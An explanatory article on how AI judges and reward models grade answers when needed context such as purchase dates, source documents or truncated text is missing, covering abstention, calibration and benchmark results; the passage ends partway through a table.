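# How AI judges should act when the context needed to grade an answer is missing

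## What an AI judge needs to see, and what can be missing

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. Companies and researchers use AI judges to score models on benchmarks, monitor products already in use, and generate the training signal for new models. Human graders did this work first and remain the standard of comparison, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic metrics are cheap but need a fixed target. An exact-match test, for example, works only if somebody has written down the right answer in advance. A language model can apply written criteria to free-form text, and it does so faster and more cheaply than human graders.

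*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judging as a function, v = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and v is the verdict. The judge model has only x, C and what it learned in training to go on. The right grade often depends on something that is in neither x nor C.

A reward model does a related job and returns a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as the better. In the standard version, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a grader prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

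P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The probability that a reward model prefers one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward models: training language models, filtering data, and picking the best of several candidate answers. A standard reward model outputs only a score, so it can't signal that the prompt lacked something. A low score means that the answer is worse than the alternatives, and it doesn't show how unsure the model is.

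### What goes into a grading prompt

A typical grading prompt contains instructions, the user's question, the answer or answers to grade, and a required output format. Many prompts add a rubric (written criteria) or a reference answer (a known correct answer). Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. Its instructions are to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the two answers. Only the question and the two answers change from case to case.

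Other designs give the judge more context. For example, checks on systems that answer from retrieved passages usually include those passages. But Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard templates have no slot for the system prompt and policy that the graded system had to follow, or for the tools it called.

Verdicts come in three common formats. The simplest is pass or fail. The judge in *EvoRubrics* (2026), a method that uses rubrics as training rewards, receives a conversation and a single rubric item, and returns true or false with an explanation. It may return true only if the answer meets every part of the item. The second format is a score. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 with reasoning, while one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks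 for a single integer from 0 to 100 and allows no explanation. The third is a pairwise preference, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or, where the format allows it, declares a tie. Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison dominate current benchmarking, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *JudgmentBench* that evaluators rarely justify their choice between them.

### The refund case

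Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's AI support agent on 14 March, asking to return a pair of headphones. The agent replies, politely and clearly, that the shop refunds purchases within 30 days, so she is due a refund. An AI judge must grade the reply on one rubric item: "The agent applied the refund policy correctly." The judge receives the request and the reply, but neither gives the purchase date.

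The reply is correct if the customer bought the headphones on 20 February, because 22 days have passed, but wrong if she bought them on 20 January, because 53 days have passed. The judge's prompt is identical in both cases. Changing the output format does not help. A score from 1 to 10 should be high for the February purchase and low for the January one, and if the judge has to compare this reply with one that refuses the refund, which reply is better also depends on the date.

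### Five kinds of missing context

AI judges most often lack the user's purpose and circumstances. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of research reports. A market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report each call for a different standard, so what counts as "comprehensive" or even "correct" depends on which one the user needed. A judge that receives only the request "summarise what is known about this company" cannot tell whether a two-page answer is suitably brief or leaves out too much.

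A judge may also lack a reference answer, or the knowledge to grade without one. You et al. mention a claimed drug dosage, which a judge has to compare with current prescribing information. If the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge can check the dosage against it. Otherwise, it has to rely on what it learned in training or search for evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) identifies two ways that training knowledge can fail. The judge may never have learned the fact, particularly if it is recent, rare or specialised, or it may have the relevant knowledge and still hallucinate a confident wrong verdict.

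Source documents differ from reference answers because they contain information the answer should be consistent with, but don't state the answer. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Human annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source, but to a judge that couldn't see the passages, it would look like a careful refusal to guess.

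When a judge grades an agent, a system that acts through tools, the missing context is often the agent's steps and the resulting state of its environment. Anthropic separates the trajectory, the full record of what an agent did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The steps can matter even when the outcome is fine. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk whose written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. The payment tool will issue a refund whether or not the agent confirmed eligibility, so an agent that skips the check can send the customer the same reply as one that ran it.

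Finally, software may have cut the text to fit a length limit. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models on Indian financial regulation, at one time used judging software that cut the question to 600 characters, the reference answer to 300 and the graded answer to 500, without disclosing it. The study's team later removed these limits. With a 300-character limit, if a reference answer states a rule and then gives its one important exception at character 320, the judge sees the rule but not the exception.

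The same fact can be missing for several of these reasons. The headphone customer may never have mentioned when she bought them. The agent may have looked up the date in the order record, in a step that the judge's prompt leaves out. Or she may have given the date in the first message of a long conversation, which a length limit then removed. The judge's prompt could look the same in all three cases, but the builder needs an outside source in the first, a fuller log in the second, and a bug fix in the third.

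### Gaps the judge can notice, and gaps it cannot

Some gaps are visible in the text the judge receives. A sentence may break off halfway, or an answer may refer to an attached contract that isn't in the prompt. The missing purchase date is one of these gaps, because the reply relies on a 30-day limit and the prompt has no date to count from. A capable judge can detect such a gap and report it, if the output format includes a place for that.

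Now suppose the shop's policy also excludes headphones the customer has already opened, but nobody included the policy in the prompt. Nothing in the request or the reply suggests an exclusion. A judge can notice that a reply reads oddly, as Kumar and colleagues put it, but it cannot notice a conflict with a passage it has never received. It also cannot notice a skipped eligibility check, or a length limit that happens to cut text off at the end of a paragraph.

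The limit is one of information, and a more capable judge does not escape it. Take all the cases that produce one particular prompt, and let q be the share of them in which the reply is in fact correct. Because the prompt is the same every time, the judge returns "correct" with the same probability, a, every time. Its expected accuracy is

q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − a).

Suppose 70% of the customers who receive this refund reply are inside the 30 days, so that q = 0.7. A judge that always returns "correct" is right 70% of the time. A judge that returns "correct" at random in 70% of cases (a = 0.7), to match the base rate, is right only 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). No value of a does better than 70%. Kumar and colleagues trace this general limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing an input cannot recover a distinction that the input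 does not contain.

The judge can also draw on its training, but whether that helps depends on what information is missing. Training may well have covered the standard dosage of a common drug, but it cannot have covered the date this customer bought her headphones.

### Why a forced choice hides the problem

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish two ways of collecting a rating. Under forced choice, the rater picks exactly one option. Under the alternative, the rater marks every reasonable option. With the options Yes and No, the second method allows three responses (Yes, No, or both), which forced choice reduces to two. Guerdan and colleagues propose adding a "Maybe" option and instructing raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. They are mainly concerned with ambiguous criteria, where more than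 one rating can be right. In the refund case, exactly one rating is right and the judge cannot tell which, but forced choice loses the same information.

When nothing in the prompt settles whether a reply is correct, a judge that must choose between "correct" and "incorrect" falls back on its priors. Its label is recorded alongside the labels for replies it could properly check, and later readers can't tell them apart. Badshah and colleagues call such failures silent. The record looks the same whether the judge missed the gap or noticed it but had no way to report it.

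Finer scales have the same problem. A 5 out of 10 may mean a mediocre answer or one the judge could not assess, and a tie may mean two equally good answers or a judge with no basis for choosing. A separate confidence field is better. The judge prompt in *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, requires a confidence value from 0 to 1 alongside the grade, where 0 means "the score is a guess". But the grade must still be CORRECT or INCORRECT, so the confidence value helps only if whoever uses the grades takes it into account. Anthropic recommends the more direct fix of letting the judge return "Unknown" when it does not have enough information.

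### The available responses

If the missing information could change the grade, the builder of a judge has five options, and can combine them:

- Recover the missing material from the system that produced the case. In the refund example, this means going back to the full conversation or to the agent's log, where the order record may be sitting untouched.
- Look up the fact in a source outside the case, such as the shop's order database or, for public facts, the web.
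- Infer it from what the prompt does contain. If the customer writes that the headphones "arrived last week", a purchase within the past 30 days is likely, though a long delivery delay could still make it false.
- Give a conditional verdict, which states the assumption it rests on: "correct if the purchase date is 12 February or later". A person or a program that has the date can finish the job.
- Abstain, which means returning no verdict and recording that fact. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats a query that nobody could answer as given separately from a query on which the model's own confidence is low. Both occur in judging, and a stronger judge model can help only with the second.

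### Coverage, error rate and calibration

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a judge that may abstain. Coverage is the share of answers on which the judge gives a verdict, and the error rate among accepted verdicts is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls this error rate selective risk, and Badshah and colleagues call it the false discovery rate.

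Suppose a judge receives 1,000 support replies, gives a verdict on 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80%, and its error rate among accepted verdicts is 5% (40 of 800). Most such judges give a verdict only when their confidence reaches a set threshold, and abstain otherwise. Raising the threshold might leave 500 verdicts with 10 errors, which is 50% coverage and a 2% error rate. The two numbers need to be read together, because a judge can avoid every error by grading almost nothing. Developers choose the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of examples whose correct verdicts they already know.

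When a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 80%, it is correct 80% of the time (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). A judge that returns "correct" with 70% confidence for every refund reply of the kind above is therefore perfectly calibrated if 70% of those customers are inside the window, even though it cannot tell one customer from another. With a confidence threshold of 60%, it accepts all of these verdicts and gets 30% of them wrong, while with a threshold of 80% it abstains on every one.

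## Decide whether the missing information could change the grade

A missing fact matters to a grade only if different values would lead to different verdicts. To find out, the judge can grade the answer under each plausible value and compare the verdicts. If they are all the same, the judge can return that verdict without looking anything up. If they differ, the judge has to find the fact or report that its verdict depends on it.

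The judge can't grade the refund reply without the purchase date, because the verdict changes if the customer bought the headphones before 12 February. But suppose she mentions that she bought them in a clearance sale, and the judge's prompt includes a policy that clearance items are non-refundable. The agent's promise of a refund is then wrong whatever the purchase date, so the judge can mark it incorrect.

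A partial clue can be enough too. The customer might write that she has worn the headphones every day since Christmas, without saying when she bought them. By 14 March, even a purchase on Christmas Day would be 79 days old, so she is outside the 30 days whatever the exact date.

### Applying the test

Let V(x, z) be the verdict on answer x when the missing fact has value z, and let Z be the set of plausible values. The verdict is determinate if V(x, z) is the same for every z in Z.

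Choosing Z is the hard part. The judge will treat open questions as settled if Z contains only the most likely values, but no verdict will ever be determinate if Z contains every imaginable possibility, such as a corrupted order record or a policy that changed this morning. In the refund case, a workable rule is to include every purchase date that occurs in the shop's real return requests, however rarely. The builder can leave out possibilities that would cast just as much doubt on a grade given with full information.

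When two facts are missing, the judge has to vary them together. Suppose the judge isn't given the purchase date or told whether the customer has opened the box, and the policy excludes opened headphones. If it assumes the box has been opened and varies only the date, the reply is wrong every time. The same happens if it assumes a January purchase and varies only whether the box has been opened. But the reply is correct if the headphones were bought in late February and are still sealed.

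Many rubrics add up points and compare the total with a pass mark, T. The judge needs only two totals. S_min gives every unknown item zero points, and S_max gives every unknown item full points. The answer is certain to pass if S_min ≥ T and certain to fail if S_max < T. The unknown items can change the result only if S_min < T ≤ S_max. Suppose a rubric has five one-point items and a pass mark of 4, and only the refund item is unknown. A reply that meets all four other items passes with 4 or 5 points, and a reply that meets two of them fails with 2 or 3. The purchase date matters only for a reply that meets exactly three of the four.

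A judge can tell which of two answers is better even when it cannot grade either one alone. If both replies promise the refund and one is rude, the purchase date makes both promises right or both wrong, so the polite reply is better either way.

### Weighing the possibilities and the cost of finding out

When the verdict does depend on the missing fact, the judge can still estimate how likely the answer is to be correct:

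P(correct) = Σ P(c) × V(c),

where the sum runs over the possible contexts c, P(c) is the probability of each context, and V(c) is 1 if the answer is correct in that context and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the shop's past return requests break down as follows.

| Days since purchase | Share of requests | Refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 45% | correct |
| 15–30 | 25% | correct |
| 31–60 | 20% | wrong |
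| Over 60 | 10% | wrong |

The probability that the reply is correct is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Evidence in the prompt changes the shares. If the customer writes that the headphones arrived last week, the four shares might become 80%, 17%, 2% and 1%, which would raise the probability to 0.97. The shares have to come from similar cases. Figures for all purchases would be misleading, because people who ask for a refund are not a random sample of buyers. If the verdict is determinate, the shares don't matter, because V(c) is the same in every row.

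The same numbers show when the fact is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, L the cost of a wrong verdict, and k the cost of a lookup that always returns the true date. Without the lookup, a judge that picks the likelier verdict is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The lookup therefore pays for itself if

k < L × min(p, 1 − p).

If a wrong verdict costs the shop $1 in staff time and a query to the order database costs 2 cents, then at p = 0.70 the query avoids an expected loss of 30 cents, so it is clearly worthwhile. At p = 0.99 it avoids an expected loss of only 1 cent, so the judge should skip it. The judge should also skip it when the verdict is determinate, because the query then avoids no loss.

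Three complications are common in practice. If the judge may abstain, at a cost of, say, 10 cents for a human reviewer, the lookup must also cost less than 10 cents, or abstaining is cheaper. Errors may also have unequal costs. If wrongly approving a reply costs $5, because the agent will repeat the mistake, and wrongly rejecting one costs $1, then "correct" has an expected cost of $1.50 and "incorrect" of $0.70. "Incorrect" is therefore the cheaper verdict even though the reply is probably right, and the lookup is worth up to 70 cents. Finally, some missing information affects many answers. Finding a policy document may settle a thousand verdicts, whereas a purchase date settles one, so the document is worth the total it saves across all of them.

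### How models handle incomplete cases

A model that knows the rules of a task may still not check whether missing information matters. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical scoring systems, which add points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold. The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A total of 2 or more means high risk. A patient with an earlier stroke is therefore at high risk even if the record has no information about diabetes. If the record gives only an age of 65, the patient's risk level can't be determined.

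The benchmark has 94 invented cases based on 16 scoring systems, all written and checked by a physician. The description is complete in 32 cases, incomplete but sufficient to determine the answer in 30, and too incomplete to determine it in 32. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Each model answered cases only for scoring systems it had already explained correctly, so errors are unlikely to come from ignorance of the rules.

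All eight models were right at least 93% of the time when the descriptions were complete. The table shows their combined errors on the incomplete ones.

| Prompt | Errors when the answer was open | Errors when the answer was settled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 126 of 226 (56%) | 24 of 214 (11%) |
| Think step by step | 102 of 226 (45%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |
| Step by step, with a strong warning to abstain if unsure | 82 of 226 (36%) | 29 of 214 (14%) |

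Step-by-step reasoning reduced both kinds of error. The warning, which told the model that its mistakes would get the questioner fined and imprisoned, then cut premature verdicts by 20 but added 8 errors on cases the record settled. The tradeoff was large for Llama 4 Maverick, whose accuracy rose from 73% to 86% on open cases but fell from 81% to 62% on settled ones. Gemini 3 Pro, however, improved from 43% to 67% on open cases across the three prompts while staying at 100% on settled ones. That result is less discouraging than Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that fewer premature judgments inevitably mean more needless abstention.

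In one of the errors, a pancreatitis record covered four of the eight items in a severity score, all normal, and three abnormal items would have made the case severe. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing items and noted that three of them would have to be abnormal, but it answered "Not met" because the known results looked reassuring. In another error, on a newborn assessment, the known items already added up to the threshold of 7 points, and the one missing item could only add points. GPT-5.2 still answered "Unable to determine" because an item was missing. Errors of the first kind, in which the model assumed values for missing items, made up 102 of the 125 errors under the step-by-step prompt.

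Asking a model to check its own work did not help. When o3-pro reviewed its answers to the 32 open cases under the plain prompt, it approved all of them, including the 21 that were wrong.

If an AI judge uses a points rubric, the builder can have code, instead of the model, check whether the missing information could change the grade. The judge marks each item as met, not met or unknown, and a few lines of code compute S_min and S_max and compare them with the pass mark. The code will not abstain merely because something is missing, as GPT-5.2 abstained in the newborn case. But the model must still mark an item as unknown instead of guessing, and *ClinDet-Bench* did not test this arrangement.

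Missing information usually doesn't come with a points table. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) studies a looser version of the decision, using 731 cases from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects and from server failures at an internet company. A model starts with a brief, an opening record and a list of evidence titles, and can request more evidence for up to 15 turns. It must then either close the case by naming a cause or leave it open and say what is missing. In the main test's 64 cases, official investigators found the cause in 23 and left 41 undetermined.

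Gemini 3.8 Flash named the reference cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers overstated the evidence by presenting something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It closed all 23 cases that had an official cause and 17 of the 41 that did not. In one of those 17, a small plane failed to climb on its first two take-offs and hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini wrote that the mechanical reason for the weak cylinder could not be determined, but still closed the case.

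The 91% figure comes from an AI judge, GPT-6 Sol. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found overstatement in 55% of the same answers. Whether a claim goes beyond its evidence is hard to grade, and the true rate is uncertain. The closure figures are more reliable because measuring them doesn't require a judge. In another experiment on 23 cases, Bi and colleagues deleted the evidence that supported the conclusion and, for comparison, deleted the same number of other items instead. Gemini closed 100% of the comparison cases and 93% of the cases without the supporting evidence. Other documents may have supported some of those conclusions, but the seven-point gap suggests that Gemini's decision to close depended little on the deleted evidence.

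The team changed this behaviour by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 545 example investigations, including many that ended with the case open. According to GPT-6 Sol, overstatement fell from 97% to 35% of answers, and removing the supporting evidence now reduced closures by 26 points, up from 6. But the model barely improved at naming causes (54% before, 56% after), and it closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed, down from 81%. When the team removed the open cases from the training data, the model never left a case open. Anyone who fine-tunes a judge should therefore include examples in which abstaining is the right output.

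The study also shows that high accuracy doesn't prove a judge weighed the evidence. Most aviation and vehicle-defect cases ended undetermined, while most cases from the other accident boards ended with a cause. A rule that used only the source of each case, and none of the evidence, scored 83% when averaged over the two kinds of case, compared with 79% for Gemini. A judge could learn a similar shortcut, such as abstaining on every reply from a support channel that often lacks order dates. Deleting decisive evidence from some test cases and irrelevant evidence from others would expose this shortcut.

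Both studies tested models that decide cases, not judges that grade answers, so their error rates do not estimate a judge's. The tendency to fill a gap with its most plausible value and then treat the result as fact should still carry over. The models did this even though both tests gave them an explicit way to leave the matter open, which many grading prompts do not. The answer being graded may also already assume a value, such as a recent purchase. That could make the assumption easier for a judge to adopt, but neither study measured this.

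### When the right answer admits that the question is open

In the cases so far, the judge lacked something the grade depended on. Sometimes, though, the judge has the same documents as the answering system, and those documents don't support any answer to the user's question. The judge can still determine the grade, because a system that admits the information is missing should score higher than one that hides this.

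*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how many feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire lies than nearby Lake Kanasatka. The documents give the lakes' sizes and locations but not their elevations. One answer explains that the elevations are missing. The other also says so, but then uses "typical elevations" to conclude that the difference is about 6 feet. If the rubric grades whether the documents support the answer, the first answer wins whatever the true difference is. But if it grades only whether the answer is true, the missing elevations could change the verdict, because 6 feet might be right. The builder has to decide which criterion the rubric uses before the judge can apply the test.

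Similarly, suppose the agent in the refund case had no access to the order record, and the rubric item is "The agent promised a refund only if it had confirmed that the customer was eligible." The judge doesn't need the purchase date to grade this item, because a reply that asks for the date meets it and a reply that promises the refund breaks it, even if the customer bought the headphones yesterday.

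To grade such answers, a judge first has to establish whether the documents settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that later work built on. A question and a set of documents have sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the documents. The answer must be of the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but nobody has to know the correct answer.

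The definition is stricter than it may look. If the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the document says that Ali lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. If the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. This is the test for a determinate verdict, applied to the question instead of the grade. The two cities are the plausible values, and the train journey rules out the one in Texas.

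Joren and colleagues then automated the check. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given only the question, the documents and one worked example, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult items. Without the example, it agreed on 87%. Checking whether a known correct answer appeared in the documents reached 81%, even though that method needs a reference answer and Gemini did not. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because the rater never sees the answers the judge will compare, so a fluent answer cannot influence it.

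The study also found that leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. These included questions that the models could not answer without the documents, so partial evidence evidently helped. A judge that marks every attempted answer as false when the documents are insufficient would therefore make many mistakes. It can instead mark an answer as unsupported by the documents, which does not imply that the answer is false.

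Documents may also cover only part of a question. The best answer then addresses that part and says that the documents don't cover the rest, and the judge has to grade the two parts separately. In a small pilot study of such questions, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the comparison between two models depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, one model appeared to do better, by a margin only just larger than chance could explain. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses, it found many more unsupported additions from both models, and the difference between them shrank to −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.08.

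### Judges often prefer an attempt to a warranted refusal

Xu and colleagues built the benchmark ContextualJudgeBench to test whether judges choose correctly when they have the documents. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers in eight categories of about 250 each. In one category, the documents answer the question, so the judge should prefer a substantive answer to a refusal, which declines to answer because evidence is missing. In another, the documents don't answer the question, so the judge should prefer the refusal. The remaining categories test faithfulness to the documents, completeness and conciseness. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and scored a point only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

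The team tested 20 models, 11 of them specially trained as judges. The table shows results in percent for o1, the best general model; SFRJudge-70B, the best specialist judge; and two other specialist judges.

| Category | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | Skywork-70B | Atla-Selene-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering is right | 96.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 74.4 |
| Refusing is right | 48.4 | 32.4 | 11.2 | 26.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 60.8 | 48.0 | 40.8 |
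| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 54.8 | 47.6 | 32.8 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 40.8 | 36.8 | 32.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 44.7 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 36.1 | 27.9 | 32.0 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.4 | 39.6 | 37.1 |

All four judges did far better when answering was right than when refusing was right. Skywork-70B chose the warranted refusal regardless of which response came first for only 11.2% of pairs. Response order could account for some of that low score, because a judge that always picked the first response would score zero. One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is a bias towards responses with concrete content. The prompt had told the judges that a faithful response should decline to answer when the documents lack the information.

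Training models as judges lowered their accuracy on warranted refusals. Llama-3.1-8B chose the warranted refusal in 43.2% of pairs, while Atla-Selene-8B, the judge trained from it, did so in 26.4%. The same training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 28.0% to 74.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that judge training data contains few warranted refusals, so the models learn that a good answer always attempts the task.

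A narrower prompt, which told the judge to prioritise whether a refusal was valid, did not reliably fix the imbalance and reversed it in some judges. Atla-Selene-8B rose from 26.4% to 88.4% when refusing was right but fell from 74.4% to 8.4% when answering was right, so its average over the two categories slipped from 50.4% to 48.4%. Measuring only warranted refusals would have made the prompt look like a large improvement. Most of the other specialist judges still did better when answering was right. Skywork-8B, for example, rose only from 12.0% to 16.8% on warranted refusals. The prompt barely affected o1, whose two scores moved from 96.0% to 94.8% and from 48.4% to 47.2%.

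These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger judges have appeared since. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for small open models on held-out pairs of answers from ContextualJudgeBench. Each answer received its own score, so order had no effect and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. General open models preferred the right answer in 74–93% of pairs when the documents settled the question, but in only 20–36% when a refusal was right. Three specialist models preferred the warranted refusal in 2%, 32% and 50% of pairs.

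Ministral-8B was fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It improved from 30% to 78% on warranted refusals and from 74% to 93% on answerable questions. The narrow prompt had not improved Atla-Selene-8B on both. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because part of its training data came from the same benchmark's training split. The warranted-refusal category also has only about 50 test pairs. Training on the preferred answers alone raised overall accuracy on the benchmark by 3.5 points, compared with 15.9 for direct preference optimisation.

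Franzone and colleagues also built a legal benchmark from 100 expert questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they prepared some sets of passages that included the supporting one and others that left out both that passage and any other on the same topic. In the original pairs, a warranted refusal averaged 12 tokens (word fragments) and the attempted answer it should beat averaged 104, so a model could learn to favour short answers without checking the passages. Training on these legal pairs alone raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on the benchmark only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Training instead on versions rewritten to similar lengths raised it to 81.8%, and adding pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised it to 84.9%. The test set also contains rewritten refusals, so some of the gain may come from recognising their form.

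AI judges labelled the legal answers, and no legal expert checked the labels. This matters most for pairs whose labels depend on legal correctness or on whether the passages support the answer. The labels for the refusal pairs are more reliable because they depend only on whether the team had removed the supporting passage and whether the answer declined. Four AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which answers declined.

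A builder can split the decision into two steps without fine-tuning. First, a rater sees only the question and the documents, and decides whether the documents settle the question. If they do, a program rules out the refusals. If they don't, it rules out the answers that claim to settle the question. The judge then compares only the remaining responses.

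## Find and repair text that was cut off before grading

Software can cut off part of an answer, question or document before the judge reads it, often without leaving any sign. The missing text is usually easy to restore because the full version often still exists. The right verdict depends on where the text was lost.

Suppose the support agent writes, "We refund purchases within 30 days, so you are due a refund, provided the box is still sealed," but the judge receives the reply only up to "due a refund". The shop's policy excludes opened headphones, so the missing condition matters.

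The agent's model may have stopped there because it reached its generation limit, the maximum number of tokens it may produce. In that case the customer never read the condition, and the judge should not give the reply credit for it. Alternatively, the model may have written the whole sentence, and the judging software cut off the end. The reply then deserves the grade it would get with the full sentence, because that is what the customer read.

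Source material can lose text too. If software cut the exclusion from the policy before the agent read it, the agent might promise the refund unconditionally. That reply matches the text the agent had but misstates the shop's policy, so the verdict depends on whether the rubric requires the reply to match that text or the actual policy. If only the judge's copy lost the exclusion, the judge may think the agent invented a condition that is in the full policy.

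| Where text went missing | Right verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, at its generation limit | Grade the text as it stands, if users face the same limit | If only the test has this limit, raise it and generate again |
| The judge's copy of the answer, question or reference | The verdict on the full text | Restore the text and judge again |
| The source, before the model answered | Check support against the short version and truth against the full one | Restore the source and generate again |
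| The judge's copy of the source | The verdict with the full source | Restore the source and judge again |

A cut-off answer can deserve a low grade for being incomplete only if it reached the generation limit, and even then it depends on whether that limit also applies outside the test. If customers receive at most 300 tokens, an agent that uses 290 of them on pleasantries has given a bad reply. If the limit exists only in the test, a low grade reflects the test's settings. The cause is easy to miss when hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning in its rerun because the model was using tokens on reasoning before it wrote any visible answer.

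### Hidden limits in the judging software

The judge in that financial-regulation study, phi4-mini, is a small model with 3.8 billion parameters. It gave 4,128 verdicts on answers from twelve models, and in 449 of them (11%) the software's undisclosed character limits had shortened the reference answer or the graded answer. The team removed the limits and judged those 449 again, which changed 19 verdicts to correct and 33 to incorrect.

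Changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out, leaving a net loss of 14 correct verdicts. That is 3.1 percentage points among the 449 and 0.3 points across all 4,128. But 12% of the affected answers changed grade, which matters to anyone who uses individual grades, for example to choose training examples or to decide which replies a person should review. The affected verdicts also came mostly from five of the twelve models, so a comparison between two models could have shifted by more than the overall average did.

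A cut could raise or lower a grade. If the reference answer loses an exception, a wrong answer can look right. An answer that ends with the result of a calculation can lose that result and look wrong, or look better if the result was mistaken.

A changed verdict may still be wrong. The human adjudicator sided with phi4-mini on only 43% of the 174 answers where it disagreed with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 52 changes therefore show how much the verdicts depended on the missing text, but not how many errors the repair removed.

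Judging again could not undo a second cut, because the software that stored the models' answers kept at most 200, 300 or 500 characters, depending on the script. As a result, 554 of the 4,128 stored answers (13%) were exactly as long as their limit allowed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the share was 31%. A cluster of answers at one exact length suggests a hidden cut and is easy to check for. The stored data also lacked the finish reason, the provider's record of whether a model ended its answer normally or hit its output limit, so the team couldn't tell how many answers had been incomplete from the start.

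The team reran eleven of the models with a common limit of 512 tokens and stored the full answers with their finish reasons. Between 0% and 5.9% of each model's answers hit the limit. Accuracy, measured here by string matching rather than by a judge, changed by −3.7 to +4.2 points for ten models and by +10.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most answers at the storage limit, yet its accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Five models also changed provider or access route between the runs, so the shifts do not measure truncation alone. Still, they do not support correcting for truncation by adding a few points to whichever model lost the most text.

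### When the prompt is too long for the judge

Every judge model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, and any prompt longer than that has to be shortened. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. The developers had been completing code in an editor, asking a chatbot for code, or requesting edits to existing code. Six of the 13 judges had limits of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so the team had to shorten some prompts. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent, first on prompts that fitted and then on those that needed shortening.

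| Judge | Limit (tokens) | Completion | Chat | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 2,048 | 42.2 / 19.0 | 29.7 / 16.3 | 36.2 / 25.7 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 4,096 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 33.3 / 22.1 | 36.6 / 34.6 |
| Prometheus 2 | 2,048 | 33.5 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 24.0 | 28.3 / 23.8 |
| Skywork Critic | 4,096 | 49.4 / 31.8 | 52.1 / 51.1 | 33.8 / 25.2 |
| PairRM (reward model) | 2,048 | 53.8 / 48.5 | 52.6 / 50.7 | 50.0 / 45.8 |
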